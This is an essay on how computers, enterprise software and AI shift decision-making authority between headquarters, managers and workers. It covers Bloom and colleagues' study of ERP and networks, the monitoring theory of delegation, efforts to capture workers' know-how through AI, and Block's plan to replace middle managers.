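Economists and management scholars have long argued about whether computers would centralize decisions. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would move decisions to the top of large companies. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) explains the reasoning behind this and similar forecasts. Middle managers mostly carried information between top managers and the people who ran operations. If computers could carry it instead, top managers could bypass the middle and make more decisions themselves. A few middle managers would rise into more creative jobs with wider control, while most would sink into routine ones, leaving the company shaped like an hourglass.

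Other researchers expected the middle of the management pyramid to grow. They argued that middle managers also make decisions and deal with people, and that computers produce so much information that someone must select and interpret it before others can use it. When Zannetos and Sertel (1970) surveyed the debate in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, researchers already held a full range of opinions.

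### Thirty years of conflicting studies

Early evidence was mixed on whether computers centralized decisions in firms. Whisler interviewed people in 19 insurance companies and reported in 1970 that computers had removed levels of management and centralized decisions. Pfeffer and Leblebici's 1977 study of 38 small manufacturers found that computing was associated with more levels of management and more dispersed decisions. When a shoe manufacturer computerized its merchandising and production planning, its clerical staff fell by 17% and its managerial staff rose by more than 22%.

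Many of these studies counted managers, which doesn't show who made the decisions. Pinsonneault and Kraemer also point out that only one of the studies that found fewer middle managers had defined "middle manager". A first-line supervisor and someone just below the senior executives might both be counted as one, though their jobs have little in common.

Two of the studies fit the later theory that easier communication centralizes decisions and easier access to knowledge disperses them. In 1986 Crowston, Malone and Lin studied a company that introduced computer conferencing, an early form of group messaging, while it was merging two divisions. Decisions moved up the hierarchy, and the company employed fewer middle managers and more specialists near the top, though its total staff did not change. The merger could have caused some of this. In 1976 Blau and colleagues studied 110 manufacturers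 in New Jersey and found that decisions were more dispersed where the plants had their own computers, and more centralized where the computers were elsewhere, usually at head office.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer conclude that the effect of computers depends on who already has authority. Where top managers control both the computing and the company's other decisions, they tend to use computers to cut the number of middle managers. Where middle managers control both, they use computers to increase their own numbers. An earlier study looked at eight organizations in five countries that introduced computer systems to support managers. Most kept their formal structure, and the systems reinforced the existing distribution of authority.

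This explanation accounts for the conflicting results, but it also means that simple comparisons of firms can mislead. If companies with powerful plant managers buy different systems than companies with weak ones do, the technology may be correlated with dispersed authority without having caused it. A later study, *Middle Management Downsizing*, found the research still inconsistent after thirty years.

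### Separating knowledge from communication

Most of this research treated information technology as a single category. Under the knowledge-hierarchy theory, that grouping alone would produce conflicting results, because a computer makes it easier both to find things out and to ask someone else. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for technologies that mainly did one or the other.

Fifty-one interviewers telephoned plant managers at more than 4,000 manufacturers in the summer of 2006. Bloom and colleagues could match about 950 of the firms to separate records of their technology. These firms were in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and their median plant had 153 employees. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance.

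Bloom and colleagues measured each plant manager's autonomy by putting the manager's spending limit and 1-to-5 scores for hiring, new products and marketing on a common scale and averaging them. A one-point difference in this average is one standard deviation across plants. The researchers also asked whether managers or workers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. They counted workers as autonomous only if workers mostly decided both, which was the case in about 8% of firms.

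Bloom and colleagues used data on three of the technologies tracked by Harte-Hanks, a company that sells such data to computer makers looking for customers. The company's records covered 2000 to 2006.

The first, enterprise resource planning (ERP), is software that puts a company's data on production, stock, orders, staff and finance into one system. Suppose a fire closes the firm that supplies filters to an exhaust factory. With ERP, the plant manager can see how many filters he has, which orders need them soonest and who else sells them, so he can reschedule production without asking headquarters. ERP therefore serves as a proxy for plant managers' easier access to information.

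Software for computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) represents technology that makes it easier for workers to get knowledge. A production team can use it to design a prototype and program the machines that make the parts, which once required engineers from outside the team. Dedicated data lines between a company's sites represent technology that makes communication easier. Before companies had these lines, plants had to fax or mail documents to headquarters.

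Each technology could make it easier both to acquire knowledge and to communicate. The test requires only that ERP and CAD/CAM do more to help people acquire knowledge and that networks do more to help them communicate.

### What they found

The estimates below come from the November 2013 draft of the paper. They compare firms that have a technology with firms that don't, adjusting for size, industry, country, education and number of computers.

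| Technology | Estimated difference | What the theory predicts | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager's autonomy higher by 0.192 standard deviations | Higher | Yes |
| Networks | Plant manager's autonomy lower by 0.188 standard deviations | Lower | Yes |
| CAD/CAM | Chance that workers are autonomous higher by 10 percentage points | Higher | Yes |
| Networks | Chance that workers are autonomous lower by 4 percentage points | Lower | No |
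| CAD/CAM | About 28% more people reporting to the plant manager | More | Yes |
| Networks | About 2% fewer people reporting to the plant manager | No prediction | No |

The results for plant managers are the strongest, because ERP and networks had opposite effects in data from the same firms, as the theory predicts. The number of computers per employee had no clear effect, which also fits the theory. But the ERP and network estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.02 to 0.36 for ERP and about −0.36 to −0.01 for networks.

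A 2010 draft by Bloom and colleagues had smaller estimates, 0.116 for ERP and −0.110 for networks. The later estimates and their standard errors are both larger by about the same proportion, so the increase probably reflects a change of scale rather than stronger evidence.

An effect on workers is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner. Only 3% of the sample used CAD/CAM, the equivalent of about 18 of the 614 firms, so a few unusual companies could have produced the result. The finding about networks is not statistically significant in the main analysis, though Bloom and colleagues state in their 2014 abstract that networks decrease the autonomy of workers as well as plant managers. In the 2013 draft, the estimate for workers stays negative when the researchers change the controls or the measures, and in most of these variations it is significant at the looser 10% level.

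The result for the span of control is also hard to interpret. The typical plant manager had about seven direct reports in a plant of about 150 people, so most of the seven were probably supervisors, not the production workers who used CAD/CAM. If those workers needed less help, their supervisors should have noticed before the plant manager did.

The extended theory also predicts that plant managers who can learn more easily will take over some of their workers' decisions, so ERP should reduce workers' autonomy. Bloom and colleagues estimated a slightly positive effect, but the standard error was several times larger than the estimate, so the result is very weak evidence for or against the theory.

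### How much it mattered

To judge the size of the effects, Bloom and colleagues considered a 60% increase in ERP use, from 34% to about 54%. The 60% figure was about the gap in information technology per hour worked between the European Union and the United States in the early 2000s. Such an increase would raise average plant-manager autonomy by 0.038 standard deviations, or 0.025 in the 2010 draft.

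A gain of 0.038 standard deviations in autonomy is small. If autonomy follows a bell curve, a median manager who gained that much would overtake about 15 of every 1,000 other managers. Even if the manager's plant went from no ERP to full use, the manager would rise only to about the 58th percentile. That rise is roughly equal to the difference in autonomy between managers at purely domestic firms and those at subsidiaries of foreign multinationals.

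Bloom and colleagues nevertheless call the effect substantial. They calculate that a 60% increase in ERP goes with as much extra autonomy as a 38% increase in the proportion of employees with college degrees, whereas education in the United States rose by about 24% between 1990 and 2000. But by the same estimates, that rise in education would have increased autonomy by little more than 0.02 standard deviations, so both effects are small, even though the ERP effect is larger.

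The true effect may be somewhat larger, because errors in the interview scores exaggerate the differences between plants. If about half of the variation in scores is error, as the repeat interviews at other plants of the same firms suggested, the 0.038 becomes about 0.05 when measured against the real differences between plants.

The effects of different technologies can also offset each other. A 60% increase in networks would reduce plant managers' autonomy by about 0.040 standard deviations, but if ERP spread at the same time, its opposite effect would leave their autonomy almost unchanged. A company that adopted only one of the technologies would therefore see more change than the average suggests.

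### Whether the technology was the cause

Firms that already delegate a lot might be more likely to buy ERP, perhaps because their plant managers ask for it. Bloom and colleagues note that this bias would have to work in opposite directions for ERP and networks, even though firms with one were more likely to have the other. That makes a single hidden cause less likely, but there could still be separate ones, such as local managers who want ERP and a controlling headquarters that wants networks. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's account implies something like this.

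Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that influenced whether a firm bought each technology but had no other connection with how it divided its decisions. For ERP, they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader, was founded. Firms near SAP tended to adopt ERP earlier, and others could learn from them. Among 161 firms in continental Europe, doubling the distance from Walldorf lowered ERP use by an estimated 16 percentage points (0.237 times the natural logarithm of 2).

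For networks, they used the price of a leased line, which varied between countries because governments had opened their telephone markets to competition at different speeds. High prices should reduce network use most in industries that rely heavily on networks. If networks centralize decisions, plant managers in those industries should have more autonomy where lines are expensive, as in Poland, than where they are cheap, as in Sweden.

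Both methods gave results in the expected direction, but the estimates are too large to take literally. Full use of ERP raised autonomy by 1.88 standard deviations, which would move a manager from the middle to about the 97th percentile. Networks lowered it by 2.77, which would move the same manager to the bottom 1%. These effects are about ten and fifteen times the ordinary estimates, respectively. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the method may correct for errors in the data, or for the difficulty dispersed firms have agreeing on one shared system.

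Another likely reason is that neither instrument predicts the use of its technology very strongly, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, and weak instruments can give erratic estimates. With both instruments in the same analysis, the effect of networks was no longer statistically significant, and the effect of ERP was significant only at the 10% level.

Distance from Walldorf would also be a poor instrument if nearby firms delegated more for some other reason. Bloom and colleagues found that distance did not predict a firm's size, its employees' education or its use of networks, and that it predicted the use of SAP's software but not of other companies' ERP. These checks are reassuring, but they don't cover trust. According to an abstract in the World Management Survey's *Original Papers*, firms based in regions where people trust each other more are more likely to decentralize. The distance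 analysis allows for differences between countries, but trust may also vary between regions of the same country.

The instruments thus give some support for a causal effect in the predicted direction, and almost no guidance about its size.

### Does planning software really disperse decisions?

ERP gives headquarters the same data as the plant, so it could also be a communication technology. To find out how companies used it, Bloom and colleagues had questions added to a 2008 survey of information-technology managers at 431 German and Polish manufacturers. About three quarters agreed that ERP gave top managers more and better information, but only about a third agreed that it helped top managers pass information and instructions to employees faster. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers averaged 3.8 for the first statement and 2.8 for the second. Answers about middle managers followed a similar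 pattern.

The survey supports treating ERP mainly as a source of information. But its questions about communication were about messages going down the hierarchy, while the theory emphasizes the expert time needed to answer a question from below. If ERP let an executive understand a plant's problem in two minutes instead of twenty, it would save that time without sending anyone an instruction.

The respondents also thought that ERP gave top managers about as much information as it gave middle managers. Headquarters could use that information to take decisions away from the plant, as Mrs. Fields' Cookies did with its shops.

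Older studies of similar systems suggest that the average effect in Bloom and colleagues' data could include firms where planning software did the opposite. According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, an integrated information system at General Motors gave top managers direct access to information that middle managers had controlled, though it also connected people in different parts of the company. In a 1980 study, Björn-Andersen and Pedersen found that a radio and television manufacturer's computerized production and scheduling system increased the influence of the managers who controlled access to it but reduced users' discretion. Each example is a single company, and both systems were much more limited than ERP.

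### Measuring results and watching conduct

In the knowledge hierarchy, the plant manager and headquarters want the same thing. If their interests differ, a system that tells headquarters more about the plant can either increase or reduce delegation. Bloom and colleagues take the explanation from *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), by the economist Canice Prendergast. A company that can measure a manager's results well can pay him for them and leave the decisions to him, while one that can measure his conduct well can tell him what to do and check that he does it.

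In an invented example, a plant manager must choose between two ways of running a production line, and the right choice is worth $100,000. He can tell which is right 90% of the time, while headquarters can tell only 60%. On a fixed salary, he picks the method he finds easier, which is right half the time, so the company can expect $50,000.

If the company pays the employee for results, he uses his knowledge and the expected value rises to $90,000. But results also depend on luck, and he wants an extra $35,000 to accept that risk. That leaves the company with $55,000, so it is just worth paying for results and letting him decide. If the company then installs a sensor that shows which method he is using, it can order him to use the one it prefers and expect $60,000. It therefore stops delegating, even though he still knows more than headquarters.

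If the company instead finds a measure of results that depends less on luck, he might need only $10,000 of extra pay. Delegating would then be worth $80,000, and the company would let him decide even if it had the sensor.

Baker and Hubbard (2004) found that companies brought more trucking in-house once on-board computers could show how carefully employees drove. A driver who owns his truck has a good reason to be careful, because he pays for the wear himself. With better information about drivers' conduct, companies had less need for that incentive.

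This is what Prendergast's distinction predicts, and the technology is more clearly linked to monitoring than ERP is. However, bringing trucking in-house changes the boundaries of the firm. It reduces delegation only to the extent that independent drivers make decisions that employed drivers don't. That is probably true of how to drive and look after the truck, but an employed driver may still choose his own route.

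Monitoring could also explain Bloom and colleagues' findings about plant managers. ERP records results such as production, deliveries and sales, so it might lead headquarters to delegate more. Networks might let headquarters watch how managers work, which could lead it to delegate less. Bloom and colleagues say they had no clear expectation about which kind of monitoring the technologies they studied would improve.

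Bloom and colleagues tested whether ERP dispersed decisions by making it easier to pay for results. If it did, ERP's effect should have shrunk when they controlled for the share of the plant manager's pay that was a bonus. The effect stayed almost the same, at 0.193, as did the effect of networks, at −0.187. Controlling for the raise that a plant manager got on promotion also made little difference. They call this a crude test, since firms have other ways to reward results. For example, a headquarters with better data could give managers more freedom and dismiss those who did badly.

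If networks centralize decisions by making it easier to get advice from a distance, they should have a larger effect when headquarters and the plant are in different places. The estimated effect of networks was −0.289 in those firms and −0.106 where the two shared a site. The difference fits this explanation but could easily be due to chance, and it could also arise because networks make distant monitoring easier.

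CAD/CAM's association with workers' autonomy is harder to explain by monitoring. It helps workers solve design problems, but there is no obvious reason why it would help managers measure results better. This favours the knowledge hierarchy explanation, though too few firms used CAD/CAM to settle the question.

### Learning from other companies

Headquarters can learn what its managers know without watching them. Once many companies have used a new machine, for example, headquarters can judge from their experience whether it is worth buying. *Technology, Information and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and three other economists, models a manager who knows more than headquarters about a new technology but may use that knowledge for his own ends. In the model, as information from other firms builds up, headquarters needs him less and takes back control.

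In the model, firms delegate more when they are close to the technological frontier, because few others have tried what they are trying. They also delegate more in industries where firms differ a lot, because other firms' experience is a poor guide, and when they are young, because they have little experience of their own. The economists found all three patterns among French and British firms in the 1990s. These are correlations, and young firms at the frontier may delegate for other reasons, such as having more educated staff. But the patterns suggest that a new technology could disperse decisions while it is unfamiliar and centralize them later, even if the technology itself doesn't change.

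*Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) found that large American companies that used computers heavily tended to give workers more authority and employ more skilled staff. Companies that combined all three also tended to be more productive. Economists call these complements because each is worth more when the others are present. A computer that shows a worker what customers want is more useful if the worker may act on the information, and a well-trained worker will act on it better.

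Bloom and colleagues took their questions about workers' autonomy from this study, but they point out that research of this kind treats a firm's organization as given. The study shows that dispersed firms get more from computers, which would give a firm that buys computers a reason to disperse its decisions, but it doesn't show that firms did so. Neither this study nor the one by Acemoglu and his co-authors separates information technology from communication technology. One review in the World Management Survey's list concludes that information technology appears to foster decentralization, while another describes the relationship as complex.

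The dispersal these studies found is consistent with the knowledge hierarchy if the computers of the 1990s did more to give people information than to connect them to their superiors. That is possible, since many companies had computers before they had fast networks, but neither study tests it.

### What carries over to AI

Bloom and colleagues could separate the effects of knowledge tools from those of communication tools because companies bought them as different products. An AI assistant can do both jobs, so a study that compared firms with and without AI would mix the two effects, as a study that counted computers per employee would. To apply Bloom and colleagues' method, researchers would need to know who in the company asks the AI questions and what they do with the answers.

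ERP also left more of the decision to the manager than AI might. After the fire at the filter supplier, the software could show him his stock and orders, but he had to decide which customers would wait. An AI system could rank the customers by a rule that headquarters had chosen. ERP's dispersing effect is therefore a better guide to AI that helps managers find and understand facts than to AI that tells them what to do.

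Prendergast's distinction applies to AI with little change. If AI helped headquarters judge a manager's results more fairly, for example by separating his contribution from luck, headquarters would have a reason to delegate. Using AI to read his messages and check how he worked would instead give it a reason to issue instructions. In the invented example, AI could also change who knows more. If it let headquarters pick the right method 95% of the time, giving orders would be worth $95,000, and delegating would no longer be worthwhile even with a perfect measure of results.

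The size of the effects in 2006 is weak evidence about AI, because the firms were medium-sized manufacturers and ERP gave their managers better data but could not reason about it. The time that earlier technology took to change firms may be a better guide. Brynjolfsson, Malone and Gurbaxani studied American industries between 1975 and 1985 and, according to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, found delays of up to five years before investment in information technology had its full effect on organization. AI may spread faster, but a company can install it in a week and still take years to rewrite its spending limits and job descriptions. Early studies of AI could therefore find little change in formal authority even if a large change is coming.

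Blau and colleagues' finding about where companies kept their computers doesn't apply directly to AI, since a plant and its headquarters can use the same AI from the same distant data centre. The closest equivalent to the computer's location is control over the AI system's settings. If Pinsonneault and Kraemer are right, a company whose headquarters already controls its software and main decisions will probably use AI to centralize further, while one whose plants choose their own systems may use the same AI to give the plants more independence.

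## Whether AI can capture what people on the spot know

A café manager knows how many sandwiches he sold yesterday. He also orders less milk before a holiday out of habit, knows how to calm angry customers, and has heard from a builder that the road outside will close on Monday. Some of his regulars want things they have never asked for. To run the café as well as he does, headquarters would need all of this knowledge, and AI would have to obtain each kind differently.

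### Recorded facts

Sales records are the easiest to obtain, and some companies used them to centralize decisions long before modern AI. Debbi Fields, the founder of Mrs. Fields' Cookies, didn't want to open a second shop because she couldn't be there to check the quality and decide how much to bake. Her husband Randy, who knew computer science, called his solution "a human Xerox machine" in an interview for Perishable Pundit's *Pundit's Pulse Of The Industry*. He would find out what the best managers did and write it into software for every shop.

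Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount that by the 1980s the software used forecasts of customer traffic to work out when each shop should mix dough and bake, and whether it should call in more staff. It also scheduled the free samples. Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was now "to execute the plan – not to plan".

The shops lost authority, but they did not all have to sell the same things. Milk chocolate cookies sold well on the West Coast and badly on the East Coast, and some shops sold more brownies while others sold more muffins. Randy Fields built these differences into the software. A separate forecast for each shop avoids much of the problem Hayek saw in statistics, which is that they lump together things that differ from place to place.

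In 1993 Mrs. Fields gave its lenders nearly 80% of the business in return for debt relief. The Los Angeles Times, in *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993), blamed heavy debt and a recession, so the company's troubles are poor evidence against its software.

Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, so that headquarters could see each item's sales as they happened. Its Retail Link system, launched in 1991, generated restocking orders for each shop automatically. Managers at headquarters chose what each shop would stock, but some of the store managers' authority went to suppliers. According to Randy Fields, who went on to sell similar software to supermarkets, Walmart gave suppliers its data and made them responsible for keeping the shelves full, however they chose to do it.

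Sales records also leave things out. They show what customers bought, but not who found an empty shelf and went elsewhere.

### Habits visible in data

Records can reveal a person's habits even if the person can't explain them. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a model of each salesperson at a company that sells to other businesses. The researchers related each salesperson's past profit margins to what the salesperson knew at the time, such as the cost of the material, the size of the order and who the client was. For example, if a salesperson usually added 20% to small orders and 12% to large ones, the model would do the same.

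This method copies the salesperson's decisions, whether or not they turned out well. The model applies good habits more consistently than a tired person would, but it also copies bad ones, such as undercharging old friends. It can't respond to anything missing from the records, such as a client's remark on the phone that a rival has run out of stock.

*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a related study of an aluminium retailer, proposes leaving the pricing decisions that need human judgment to the salesperson and the rest to the model. This resembles management by exception, with software instead of a worker handling the routine cases.

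### When people overrule the software

If people on the spot know things that the software doesn't, letting them overrule it should improve decisions. A car-parts retailer tested this with its merchants, and *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports that their changes reduced profitability by 5.77%. The changes lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because a new product has little sales history and the merchants' own information adds more. The merchants may have worked at headquarters, so the experiment is better evidence about human knowledge than about local authority.

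Local discretion can also look valuable because the central system is crude. Columbia Business School describes a lender whose local sales staff could negotiate discounts from central list prices, and the negotiated prices were more profitable than the list prices. But the researchers estimated, without a trial, that headquarters could have used better software and the same information to set separate prices for each market, raising profits by up to 27% above what the staff achieved.

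People who are given the right to decide may not use it at once. In an experiment described in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain let its store managers set prices. They began to do so only after two months, and then tended to raise prices.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues explain that algorithms price most products at the online retailer Zalando, but managers can override them. The managers' real authority over prices depends on how often they have the time and information to intervene.

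### Know-how learned by example

AI can also copy skills that people can't fully put into words. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known evidence, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of an AI assistant introduced among more than 5,000 customer-support workers. The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful workers and spread their ways of handling customers to the others. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most.

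This result can support both sides. A novice who would once have asked a supervisor about a difficult complaint may now settle it alone, which would disperse decisions. But the company now has its best workers' know-how in a form it can keep when they leave. It can also change the advice all its workers receive, for example by setting the assistant to recommend fewer refunds.

The rise in productivity doesn't show which effect is larger, because it doesn't measure authority. Researchers would need to know how often workers referred cases to their superiors before and after they got the assistant, and whether they were free to reject its advice.

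Ekelhart and colleagues use an invented case to show how a worker's decision can become the company's property. A support worker rejects the AI assistant's answer and grants an approved exception to a customer in hardship. The system stores both answers, and a quality team turns the worker's answer into an example for others. The company then trains the assistant on both answers and later builds the result into the next version. The company could find and delete the worker's contribution before training, but afterward it survives only as a diffuse change in the model's parameters, which nobody can reliably trace to that worker or remove.

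Companies can also pool what a team knows. A software engineer at a Seattle cloud provider told Caixin that the team had put its experience of checking code into AI "skills", which are reusable instructions. A worker who refuses to contribute may have little bargaining power, because colleagues can supply most of the same knowledge.

### Rare cases and unrecorded facts

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in the "long tail", the many situations that each occur too rarely to leave much data. They cite studies in which language models struggled to learn rare facts, and argue that people need fewer examples than models do to learn something new. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves.

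The advantage that people on the spot have over AI has probably shrunk a good deal already. The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 had no earlier solution to copy, so it is hard to argue that AI can handle only what it has often seen before. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI will choose a new factory's site on its own, partly because they think it lacks the necessary logical reasoning, but that reason now looks weak.

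But a café's problems, unlike mathematical ones, don't come with all the relevant facts. It is easy to work out that a closed road will mean fewer customers, but harder to know that the road will close. Better reasoning helps when there are few similar cases to learn from, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded.

A single note recording a local fact may be enough for AI to use it, because AI systems can search a company's files while they work. The fact need not have appeared in their training data. AI could also read every plant's daily observations, which eases Jensen and Meckling's problem that nobody knows beforehand which local fact will matter. A person on the spot or a sensor would still have to detect and record these facts.

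The AI could also ask. Marx and colleagues propose that a system check whether it has the knowledge a decision requires, and request human input if it doesn't. That would work when something is visibly missing, such as the specifications of a new car part. It would work less well for the closed road. The AI couldn't tell from the café's sales data that Monday will be unusual, so the manager might have to volunteer the news.

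Company records also often omit the reasons for a decision. A plant's files may show that it stopped buying from a supplier, but not why. If the reason was a dispute that has since ended, an AI that follows the files will keep avoiding a good supplier. Marx and colleagues argue that companies have focused on recording what happened and how to do things, and have neglected the meanings and rules behind them. Their position paper does not test current systems.

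Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention one direct test of whether AI can run a local business. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude make every key decision for a small shop. The shop made no profit, and some of Claude's choices were comically bad. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence of what AI could do now.

### What people want

Companies already infer people's wishes from what they buy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. A shopkeeper once knew this better than any distant executive, but Walmart can now find it in its sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that such predictions are less accurate for people with unusual tastes.

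Sales data also cover only what was on offer. A café that has never sold soup has no record of the customers who would buy it. The manager might find out whether customers want soup by chatting to them, but headquarters could also find out by trying soup in ten cafés or having an AI system ask customers when they order.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that people may want a human judge to pass sentence or a human pilot to land the plane, even if AI can do it as well. Such wishes limit centralization even when AI can predict them perfectly, because knowing what someone wants doesn't settle who should decide.

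### Why share what you know?

If people expect AI to take their knowledge, they have less reason to record it or even acquire it. In the earlier example of a single café owned by headquarters, an extra hour of the manager's effort added $60, and he received half of that, $30, because whatever he learned stayed with him.

Suppose that AI copies each new thing he learns, so that headquarters could earn $40 of the $60 without him. His presence then adds only $20, and he receives half of that, or $10. If he needs at least $15 to make the extra hour worthwhile, he won't put it in now, though he would have before. Headquarters gets the knowledge he already has but loses what he would have learned next year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralization may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

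Headquarters could pay a café manager for what he learns, but a contract can't list facts that neither of them knows yet. Paying for general expertise is easier. *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (Token Runner, 2026) cites a *60 Minutes* report that people who train AI typically earn $20 to $200 an hour. A doctor can sell medical judgment to several AI companies, but hardly anyone except the café's owner would buy the manager's knowledge of his regulars.

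*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people share less with AI than with other people. Sixty-one professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources each did a simulated task, such as negotiating a customer's discount. A language model turned their answers, reasoning and conversations into reusable instructions. The researchers then asked the participants whether an organization could add this material to a shared store. They told some participants, chosen at random, that AI systems would use it, and others that human professionals would.

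In the AI group, 23 of 30 people agreed (76.7%), compared with 30 of 31 in the human group (96.8%). The difference is statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. People in the AI group expected to lose more influence and control, and some worried about being replaced. Their answers were broadly similar when the researchers asked about adding the material to a real store.

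Most participants still agreed to share their knowledge, which suggests that reluctance alone won't stop companies from collecting it. But the participants had less to lose than workers whose own employer asks for what they have learned over years of experience.

Workers can also agree to share what they know but leave out the most important parts. China Daily's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes an "anti-distillation" tool, created after a program that turns workers' experience into AI skills went viral. The tool rewrites a worker's files so that they look complete and professional but lack the core know-how. An employer who doesn't already have that know-how may not notice that it's missing.

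Withholding knowledge also hurts the worker. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that it may mean giving up tools that people now use to do their jobs. For example, a support worker who stops correcting the assistant keeps her knowledge from the company but gets worse help with her later calls.

Instead of asking employees what they know, a company can record them as they work. In April 2026 Meta began recording its American employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, with occasional screenshots, and did not let them opt out. *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (Ars Technica, 2026) quotes a memo telling staff that they could improve Meta's models "simply by doing their daily work". Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce.

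More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some feared that AI trained on the data would replace them. Meta suspended the recording in June, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. The recording was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed.

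Meta wanted to teach AI how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts, and it has not explained how it used the data. The episode therefore shows that recording can provoke resistance, but it does not show whether recording can capture an experienced manager's judgment.

The law may give workers little protection. Chen, in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, examines several areas of law, including privacy, copyright, trade secret and contract, and concludes that they provide little of the protection they seem to offer. *When workers become 'skills'* argues that workers who accept a wage do not thereby hand over the judgment they have developed through practice. Even if employers are not entitled to that judgment, the argument does not stop them from copying what they can already record.

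Ekelhart and colleagues propose designing AI systems so that workers can take some of their know-how with them. These systems would record who contributed what and store each general lesson separately from the confidential case it came from. In the café example, if the manager could earn $20 elsewhere from what he learned in the extra hour, his reward would rise from $10 to $20, and the hour would again be worth the $15 of trouble. Ekelhart and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a system can reliably separate the lesson from the case.

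## Who decides in firms that have adopted AI

Many companies that adopt AI also cut managers, and some present this as giving employees more power. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, partly to remove layers of management. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained about well-intentioned middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", and wanted employees to have more ownership of their work. Meta's AI team now has 50 employees for every manager, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026).

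A manager with 50 subordinates and a 40-hour week has at most 48 minutes a week for each, so the subordinates may well decide more than before. But senior executives might have taken over the departed managers' decisions, or software might now do the checking. The ratio of employees to managers would be the same in all three cases.

### Flatter firms before AI

Large American companies were losing layers of management long before they had AI assistants. Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, studied job descriptions, reporting lines and pay in more than 300 of them during the late 1980s and the 1990s. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose significantly, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell.

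This could mean that division heads had lost a superior who checked their decisions, or that the chief executive now watched them more closely. Evidence on pay gives some support to dispersal, at least near the top. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes Rajan and Wulf's finding that pay and long-term incentives were becoming "more like a partnership", which is how a company might pay people it trusts to make decisions.

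Wulf later found, with Guadalupe and Li, that many of the chief executive's new subordinates were functional managers, who run one kind of work, such as finance or marketing, for the whole company. In The European Business Review (2012), they called this "functional centralization" and argued that it moved power up, not down. If a manufacturer appoints a chief purchasing officer to choose the machines for every division, the division heads no longer choose their own, even if they are now one level closer to the chief executive.

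Guadalupe, Li and Wulf link the trend to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business and spending more on information technology. Both changes would make central coordination more worthwhile, since similar divisions can share a purchasing system more easily than unrelated ones can.

This evidence of a shift in power is indirect because it comes from job titles and reporting lines, not from records of who made each decision. It also covers only the top of the hierarchy, so it can't show whether shop-floor workers gained or lost authority. But it does show that a firm can become flatter and more centralized at the same time.

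### Block's plan to replace middle managers

In February 2026 the payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs, about 40% of its workforce. Five weeks later its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha of the venture-capital firm Sequoia published an essay with an unusually detailed plan for running the smaller company with AI in place of middle managers.

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha argue that hierarchies exist mainly to carry information. A leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large organization needs many layers, and each one slows information down. They trace this arrangement to the Roman army, which grouped soldiers into units of eight, 80, 480 and about 5,000.

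At Block, AI would carry the information instead. Block's employees work remotely and leave a record of their discussions, designs and problems. AI would use these records to maintain a "world model" of the company, a current picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the resources are. A second model would use payment data to describe each customer and merchant. An "intelligence layer" would then combine Block's basic services, such as loans and payments, into offers for particular customers.

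The plan has three roles for people:

- Individual contributors build and run one part of the system, and make decisions about that part without waiting for instructions.
- Directly responsible individuals each take on a problem that cuts across teams, such as merchants leaving Square. They might have 90 days and "full authority" to draw on the teams they need.
- Player-coaches help other employees develop but also do technical work themselves.

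Nobody would be a permanent middle manager. Block had described the same roles to investors on 5 March, according to Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Investor update summary* (2026).

The newsletter SavvyMonk reports that Dorsey wants only two or three layers between himself and any employee, down from five. If every manager in a company of 6,000 had the same number of direct reports, each would need about four with five layers, between eight and nine with three, and about 18 with two. Having three layers is less radical than it sounds, since managers' spans of control would be barely wider than the Roman army's. With two layers, AI would need to do much of what managers do now.

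### Who would settle each decision

Dorsey and Botha expect the system to identify what Block should build. If it can't put together an offer because Block lacks a necessary service, that service goes on the list of things to build. Product managers would no longer have to guess what customers want.

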